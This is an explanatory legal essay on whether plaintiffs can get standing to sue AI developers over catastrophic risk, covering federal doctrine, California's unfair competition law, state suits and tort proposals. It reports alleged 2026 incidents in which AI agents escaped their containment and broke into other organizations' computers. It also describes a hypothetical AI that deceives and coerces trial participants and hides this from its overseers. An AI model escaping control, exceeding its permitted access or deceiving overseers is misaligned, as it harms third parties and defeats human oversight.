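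The last row poses a special problem for claims about extinction. NRDC could argue that a few of its members would almost certainly get cancer, even though nobody knew which ones. That argument depends on one member's cancer being largely independent of another's. Extinction would kill every member at once, so adding members does not make it likelier that at least one of them will be harmed. The Supreme Court has also rejected a version of NRDC's argument. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), Justice Breyer reasoned in dissent that environmental groups with hundreds of thousands of members were bound to include someone whom a new forest rule would affect. The majority required the groups to identify a particular member who would be affected at a particular place.

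The figure of 8,000 is also an awkward basis for standing, because nearly all of those deaths are other people's. They are a good reason for Congress to act, but standing depends on the plaintiff's own stake, which is the same whether or not everyone else dies too. If a court valued each life at $10 million (an illustrative figure), her expected loss would be $10, compared with $80 billion for humanity.

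Ten dollars might still be enough to count as an injury. Bradley and Young note that an injury need not be large, and they cite Bradford Mank, who would give standing to anyone if a government action raises their lifetime risk of death or serious injury by at least one in a million. The plaintiff in the example would just qualify. But Bradley and Young find the expected-value approach unstable. Nash says that any positive value is an injury, then excludes trivial ones, so a judge must again decide how small is too small. They also think Nash doesn't separate whether a harm counts from whether the mere risk of it should count.

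The probability is also hard to estimate. The Forest Service had data on dead trees, and NRDC's expert had a model of ozone and cancer. For extinction by AI, a court would have little besides expert judgment, and changing the estimate from one in a million to one in a billion cuts expected deaths from 8,000 to 8. Without some minimum standard of evidence, almost any project could attract a suit. In a case about mad cow disease, a dissenting judge compared suing over such a remote harm to suing NASA for not doing enough to stop meteorites.

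### A harm that everyone shares

To support standing, even a large risk must be particularized, meaning that it affects the plaintiff individually, and extinction would affect everyone. The Virginia Law Review article *What is Standing Good For?* raises the apparent paradox that a court can hear a case when a few people suffer harm but not when a great many do.

The Supreme Court has partly resolved whether a widely shared harm can support standing. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted information that they believed a lobbying group had to disclose by law. The Court held that they had standing, even though many other voters lacked the same information. Courts refuse to hear abstract grievances, such as a citizen's wish to see the government obey the law. But a concrete harm, such as death, can affect each person individually even when very many people suffer it.

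In *Public Citizen*, Kavanaugh raised a subtler objection, that a risk to a whole population is not particularized because everyone gets "the same dose". Bradley and Young are less sure, since each person's risk is that she herself will get cancer. Kavanaugh's own reasoning also offers a way around the objection, because he treated the car accidents themselves as the injury and accepted that they were concrete and particularized. A plaintiff who fears extinction can likewise name her own death as the injury. That should satisfy the particularization requirement, but she must still prove that her death is imminent.

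Nash considers the bar on widely shared grievances the only obstacle to his theory. He calls it prudential, meaning that judges adopted it as a matter of good sense and could relax it. Bradley and Young consider it a constitutional limit that even Congress cannot remove. If *Akins* applies, a plaintiff who fears for her life may not need the courts to relax the bar.

### Leaving probability to other rules

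Bradley and Young argue that Article III sets no standard for how likely an injury must be, so they think judges should not require a minimum probability. They would limit *Clapper* to the unusual situation in which plaintiffs cannot tell whether the challenged policy has affected them and secrecy prevents the court from finding out. Most plaintiffs know whether a policy has affected them or can learn this through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

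On their approach, a judge would first ask whether the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that the defendant's conduct reached her and threatened a kind of harm that the law behind her claim recognizes. If so, she would normally have standing. Doubts about when or whether the harm would occur would go to two other bodies of law:

- **Ripeness:** Is the dispute ready for a decision, and how much would the parties suffer if the court waited?
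- **Remedies:** Is the harm serious and close enough to justify an injunction?

A plaintiff suing over AI risk would benefit if courts treated the question as one of ripeness. A judge could no longer dismiss her case merely because she wrote "could" instead of "will", as happened to Hunt. She could also argue that nobody can sue after an extinction. But the judge might not know which system would fail, how, or what order would prevent it, and so might find the dispute unready for decision. Some courts let great hardship make up for some unreadiness, but not for a complete lack of readiness.

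Bradley and Young would generally let legislators decide whether exposure to a risk is a legal wrong, subject to the minimum that *TransUnion* set. Under their approach, a statute giving people a right not to be put at risk by an unsafe AI model would considerably strengthen a plaintiff's case for standing.

Bradley and Young's proposal would leave much of the difficulty in place, however. The plaintiff would still need facts to support her claim, and a negligence claim would still generally require harm that had already happened. They also leave uncertain causation for later work, so OpenAI could still make the argument about its competitors that it used against Hunt. And they would still require imminent harm for an injunction, so their proposal might mainly change the stage at which a plaintiff seeking only an injunction loses.

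The two professors acknowledge that some of their positions conflict with what the Supreme Court has said. A trial judge cannot ignore the Court's "certainly impending" standard even if their proposal is better, so for now the proposal is more useful to the justices than to a plaintiff.

### The incidents of 2026

A plaintiff suing over AI harms now has better evidence than Hunt offered in 2025. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed in a California state court in November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organizations allege that, in a series of incidents, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from the environments meant to contain them and broke into other organizations' computers without any human telling them to. They add that OpenAI took days to discover the first incident, and that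 developers were later reported to be investigating thousands of similar events. A plaintiff in federal court could allege the same facts.

These allegations concern what AI systems have already done. If they are true, it is no longer speculative that a system can act outside its developer's control, but the later links in the chain still are. A judge who examined each step as Alito did would want to know how a break-in at a database would lead to mass death.

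The plaintiffs also quote the developers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said there is about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Google DeepMind researchers wrote that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might "permanently destroy humanity".

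A company would find it awkward to call a risk speculative after its own chief executive had put a number on it. If a judge accepted 25%, the choice between measures would hardly matter, because each plaintiff's own risk could be large. But Amodei did not say that the bad outcomes all involve death. His estimate also covers the future of AI in general, not the risk that one company's next model would add, and it has no date. The Supreme Court has held that an injury five years away was too remote in time for a politician to challenge campaign rules, and a harm forecast for 2030 is only slightly closer.

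*City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) is a further obstacle. Police officers stopped Adolph Lyons for a traffic violation and, he said, choked him unconscious without provocation. He sued for damages and asked for an injunction against the city's use of chokeholds. The Supreme Court held that he could seek damages but not the injunction, because the past choking did not show that he was likely to be "wronged in a similar way" again. Without that likelihood, he had no better claim to an injunction than any other resident of Los Angeles.

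An organization that an AI agent had hacked could sue for its losses, but to get an injunction it would have to show that an agent was likely to hack it again. Someone whom no agent had harmed would have a weaker case, since she could point only to what had happened to others.

*Lyons* applies less clearly to extinction. The Court doubted that the police would choke Lyons himself again, whereas extinction would by definition reach every plaintiff. However, past AI incidents are not "similar" to extinction, so they help a plaintiff only as evidence that control of these systems can fail.

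Bradley and Young read *Lyons* more narrowly. In their view, a plaintiff with a live claim for damages already has a case under Article III, and whether she also gets an injunction depends on the law of remedies. On that reading, the hacked organization would be a much stronger plaintiff than an AI safety advocate. But a judge would probably tailor the order to the organization's injury and require better protection against break-ins, not a halt to the development of more powerful models.

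## What other routes to court have been proposed or tried?

The main lawsuits of 2026 that seek to limit AI development are in state courts, where *Clapper* does not apply. The Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that Article III limits only the federal courts, and each state decides who may sue in its own courts. Some states have rules much like the federal ones, while others allow suits that a federal judge would dismiss for lack of standing.

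### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

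The commentator Pascal Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, describes two prohibitions that the nonprofits want a judge to impose. The companies could not develop or deploy systems more capable than their most advanced ones as of November 12, and they could not let AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI. On that description, the companies could keep selling the models they already had.

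California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans unlawful and unfair business practices, and a practice that breaks some other law can count as unlawful under it. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- having AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- trying to build superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches humans at most mental tasks)
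- deploying advanced AI despite a risk of catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developer may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They rely on past incidents and possible future harm, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). The judge could therefore order the companies to prevent further hacking, since hacking has already occurred, but refuse to halt work on superintelligence.

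Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence that AI systems have evaded their controls is credible, but that the plaintiffs will have a much harder time justifying the freeze. He objects that they assume people can't control a system they don't fully understand, although people use aircraft and medicines whose effects nobody can predict with certainty. California judges may also refuse a UCL injunction that would draw them into complex economic policy. An appeals court did so in 2001 in a dispute over how a health insurer paid for hospital care, and the AI companies could argue that a freeze on their industry raises far larger policy questions.

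As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Later coverage does not appear to report a ruling.

### Lost money or property

The UCL has its own standing rule. Until 2004, anyone could sue under it on behalf of the public. California voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to show an injury in fact and a loss of money or property that resulted from the unfair practice.

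The second requirement makes the UCL stricter than Article III in one respect, because a person who fears for her life has not lost money or property. *California Supreme Court Rules on Unfair Competition Law*, from the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that Proposition 64 also prevents an organization from suing over harm to its members. The nonprofits therefore cannot base standing on their members' risk of harm, as the Natural Resources Defense Council did in federal court by showing that a few of its members would probably get skin cancer.

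Organizations can rely on their own spending instead. The health insurer Aetna had a policy meant to discourage doctors from referring patients outside its network, and the California Medical Association spent staff time opposing it. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), Justice Evans wrote for a unanimous state supreme court that an organization can sue over such costs. According to the conditions quoted by the appellate law firm GMSR, the organization must already have had a genuine mission, it must have incurred the costs in response to a perceived unfair practice that threatened that mission, and the costs must be separate from those of the UCL lawsuit. An earlier California case, *Two Jinn v. Government Payment Service* (2015), had already ruled out the cost of investigations meant to produce evidence for a lawsuit, according to the legal research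 service Midpage's *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc*.

The four nonprofits make this kind of argument. They claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to address the harms that the companies' models threaten (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). If the judge accepts the claim, the money they have already spent will give them standing, and the judge will not need to decide at that stage whether a catastrophe is imminent. The Supreme Court rejected the same approach in *Clapper*, where the plaintiffs tried to base standing on the cost of their precautions.

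The argument could still fail on the facts. Public Citizen, which lost the tire case in the D.C. Circuit, has been a consumer group since the 1970s and can easily show a preexisting mission. A group founded to work on AI safety would find it harder to show what other work AI had diverted it from. Plaintiffs must also connect their spending to the practices they challenge. Money Public Citizen spent in response to AI agents breaking into computers would support a claim about hacking better than one about superintelligence.

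Federal law has meanwhile moved the other way. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical groups that opposed abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decision to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. They said the decision had forced them to spend money on studies, petitions and public education. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that this spending was not an injury. He distinguished *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a housing organization had standing after a landlord gave false information about vacant apartments to a Black woman who was checking for discrimination. In Kavanaugh's view, the landlord had directly interfered with a counseling service that the organization already ran, while the medical groups had chosen to spend money opposing the FDA's decision.

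The California Supreme Court relied partly on *Havens* when it decided *Aetna*, a year before Kavanaugh's opinion in *Alliance* narrowed *Havens*. The voters who passed Proposition 64 also declared that they wanted to stop lawyers from suing for clients who had not been injured under the federal standing requirements. The AI companies can use both points to argue that California should follow *Alliance*. But only the state supreme court can overrule *Aetna*, so the trial judge in San Francisco has to apply it for now.

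### Moving a case to federal court

A company sued in state court can sometimes move the case to federal court, a step called removal. An AI developer might do this to rely on *Clapper*, but the side that wants to be in federal court has to show that the court has jurisdiction, which includes showing that the plaintiff has standing. A developer that removed a case and then disputed standing would be undermining its own argument for federal jurisdiction.

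A company that removes a case, meaning it moves the case from state to federal court, would not get it dismissed by arguing that the plaintiff lacks standing. A federal statute requires a judge who finds no jurisdiction in a removed case to send it back to state court. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), customers sued a parking company because its receipts showed the expiration dates of their credit cards. The company removed the case and then argued that the customers had suffered no concrete harm. The federal appeals court in Chicago agreed that they had not shown standing and ordered the case back to state court. A judge can also make the company pay the plaintiff's legal costs from the removal if the company had no reasonable basis for it.

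Hunt might therefore have been better off in a Hawaii state court. He filed in federal court, so the judge dismissed his complaint when he failed to show standing. If he had filed in state court and OpenAI had removed the case, a federal judge who made the same finding would have sent it back to state court, where he thought the judges would be more generous.

The California defendants may not be able to remove their case to federal court. A company sued in its home state normally can't remove a case on the ground that the parties are citizens of different states, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in California. They would need a question of federal law, but the nonprofits are suing under a California statute. The hacking claim might raise a federal question if it depends on federal computer-crime law.

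### States as plaintiffs

State governments can often sue without showing an injury. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property but lets the state attorney general sue without showing any loss. Many other states' consumer protection laws work similarly.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. In September, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The state argued that the defendants had publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It is unclear whether the motion caused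 the pause, and the court had not ruled on it by mid-November.

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. The main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially about children. The states also complain about rogue agents, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Idaho alleges that OpenAI has created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Tuoi Tre News reports that the states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

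The states can get into court over ordinary consumer harms and raise the danger of catastrophe in the same case. However, a judge who finds that OpenAI misled parents might order it only to stop misleading them. The cases also cover only one developer. OpenAI has already replied that policy should apply to the whole industry, much as it argued against Hunt that its competitors could carry on.

The states might still win safety measures through a settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media. A similar agreement with OpenAI could restrict its research without any judge deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

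A state suing in federal court still has to satisfy Article III, but courts have sometimes treated states more favorably than other plaintiffs. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The state was losing coastal land it owned to the rising sea. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that Massachusetts had standing, even though American cars were only one source of the gases and it was unclear how much new rules would slow global warming. The majority said that states deserve "special solicitude" as plaintiffs, and that Congress had given Massachusetts a procedural right to challenge the agency's decision.

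The Hawaii judge distinguished the case because Hunt had no such procedural right. Hunt was also not a state, although the judge did not rely on that. A state suing an AI developer would do better on the second point, and it could cite *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), which let Georgia seek an injunction against private companies whose fumes were destroying forests and crops. But those harms were already visible, as was the loss of land in Massachusetts. The Court has also become less receptive to states' claims of standing. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it denied standing to two states that challenged federal immigration policy, and Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurrence that the majority had not mentioned special solicitude.

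### A right to sue created by a legislature

Congress could pass a law on dangerous AI and let private plaintiffs enforce it, but *TransUnion* limits who could sue under it in federal court. In that case, the Supreme Court imagined a Maine factory being sued under an environmental statute by a neighbor whose land it had polluted and by a Hawaii resident it had not harmed. Only the neighbor has standing, even if Congress has given both a right to sue.

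Congress has more freedom to let people sue when it creates a procedural right. It could require a federal agency to review the safety of each new frontier model and let people sue if the agency skipped a review. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Court explained that someone who lives next to the site of a proposed dam can challenge the government's failure to study its environmental effects. She doesn't have to prove that a study would stop the dam or that the dam will be finished soon, but she does need a concrete interest of her own, such as her home. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could name her life as that interest, but she would still have to convince a judge that the model threatened it.

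A state legislature could go further, because its courts do not have to follow *TransUnion*. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented in that case, warned that the decision might be a "pyrrhic victory" for the credit bureau, because state courts might become the only place to bring such claims and defendants could not move them to federal court.

Some lawyers are now challenging federal laws of this kind on a different ground. Many environmental statutes allow "citizen suits", in which private people enforce the law against polluters and any fines go to the US Treasury. In *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’*, Phillis (2026) reported in August that four pending federal cases challenged the constitutionality of these suits. The challengers, supported by the Trump administration, argue that the Constitution leaves enforcing federal law to the president and federal agencies. If courts agree,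 even a plaintiff with a clear injury could lose the right to bring such a suit.

In one of these cases, the civil rights group NAACP sued Elon Musk's xAI, alleging that it ran dozens of gas turbines without permits to power a data center near Memphis. The NAACP asked the court to halt the turbines until the company complied with the law. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, arguing that a shutdown would harm national security because the military uses xAI's AI. In another case, the Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning legal group, is defending a Tennessee town against a lawsuit over sewage.

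Many experts are skeptical of the challenge and point to a long American history of private enforcement. David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, would once have put its chance of success close to zero, but he now thinks it is "not implausible" that the current Supreme Court would accept it. A Pacific Legal Foundation lawyer said he does not object to civil rights suits that pay damages to the people wronged, or to many procedural challenges. Congress could therefore make an AI safety law less vulnerable to the challenge by requiring the developer to compensate injured people instead of paying fines to the Treasury.

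### Starting from an ordinary harm

In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people who lived near two planned nuclear power plants were allowed to sue in federal court without proving that a meltdown was likely. They challenged the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to $560 million. They argued that the limit was unconstitutional because it could leave victims without full compensation.

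The Supreme Court held that the residents had standing because the plants' everyday operation would release small amounts of radiation and warm the lakes the residents used for recreation. A trial judge had found that the companies probably would not build the plants without the cap, so striking it down would probably prevent those effects. The residents' injury did not have to be the same harm their constitutional argument was about. The Court then upheld the cap on the merits.

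For AI, the closest equivalent might be someone who lives near a data center, suffers from its noise or exhaust, and challenges a law that protects developers from liability for a catastrophe. She would have to show that the company would not run the data center without that protection. She would also need a law to challenge, because *Duke Power* did not give anyone a claim against a private company just for doing something dangerous. The Court has since emphasized that a plaintiff needs standing for each claim and each kind of relief. If the NAACP wins its case against xAI, for example, it could get an order about the turbines, but its members' exposure to pollution would not justify an order against training more powerful models.

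People who say a chatbot has already hurt them have no difficulty with *Clapper*. On the same day as the eight states, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four lawsuits in San Francisco for people they say OpenAI's products harmed, adding to a dozen earlier ones. These plaintiffs can ask for compensation, but the amount for one person's injury may be too small to change how a company handles a risk to everyone.

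### Damages for the disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts make developers pay much more for a smaller accident that reveals a risk of catastrophe. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the plaintiff's own loss, when the harm could easily have been much worse. Developers would then pay for risks that ordinary compensation can't cover. If a disaster killed a million people, the developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims, and if it destroyed the world, nobody would be left to sue.

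He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot find enough volunteers. It deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. One hundred people are badly hurt and lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in harm on average. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that comes to $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000.

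Standing would be easy to show, because the victims have already been hurt and are asking for money. The probability of catastrophe would affect only the size of the award, so a plaintiff would not have to persuade a judge that 0.2% was a "substantial risk". Weil is counting on deterrence, since developers who expect to pay for the risks they take should take fewer of them, although no judge would order them to stop.

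Weil acknowledges that current law is an obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which he thinks victims could rarely prove. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and in Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. At nine times, punitive damages would be $90 million, or 4.5% of the expected harm. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but they could not remove a limit in the US Constitution.

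A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. Weil told the AI researcher Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that he expects each side to call its own experts. Jurors would need to estimate only what the developer should have thought the risk was when it deployed that system, not the risk from AI in general, and the way the system failed would give them some evidence. He also argues that errors would matter little as long as jurors' estimates were not consistently too high or too low. That seems optimistic when a single estimate could decide whether a company owes $2 million or $2 billion.

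The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first, because without one there would be no award. If the system in Weil's example had only a 10% chance of causing a harm that led to a lawsuit, the developer would expect, before deploying it, to pay 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million, for a risk that it should value at $2 billion. A court could correct for this by raising the award tenfold to $20 billion, but Weil said that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion.

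Weil acknowledges this limit, though in 2024 he did not consider such warnings unlikely. The AI break-ins of 2026 partly support him because they gave identifiable organizations something to sue over before any catastrophe. But he also notes that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones. A developer could respond to the break-ins by better securing its test environments and still train a model capable of escaping from them.

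Weil proposes that legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A company could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the company showed that it had enough money to cover the liability itself. This rule would apply before anyone was hurt, and the government could enforce it without a private plaintiff.
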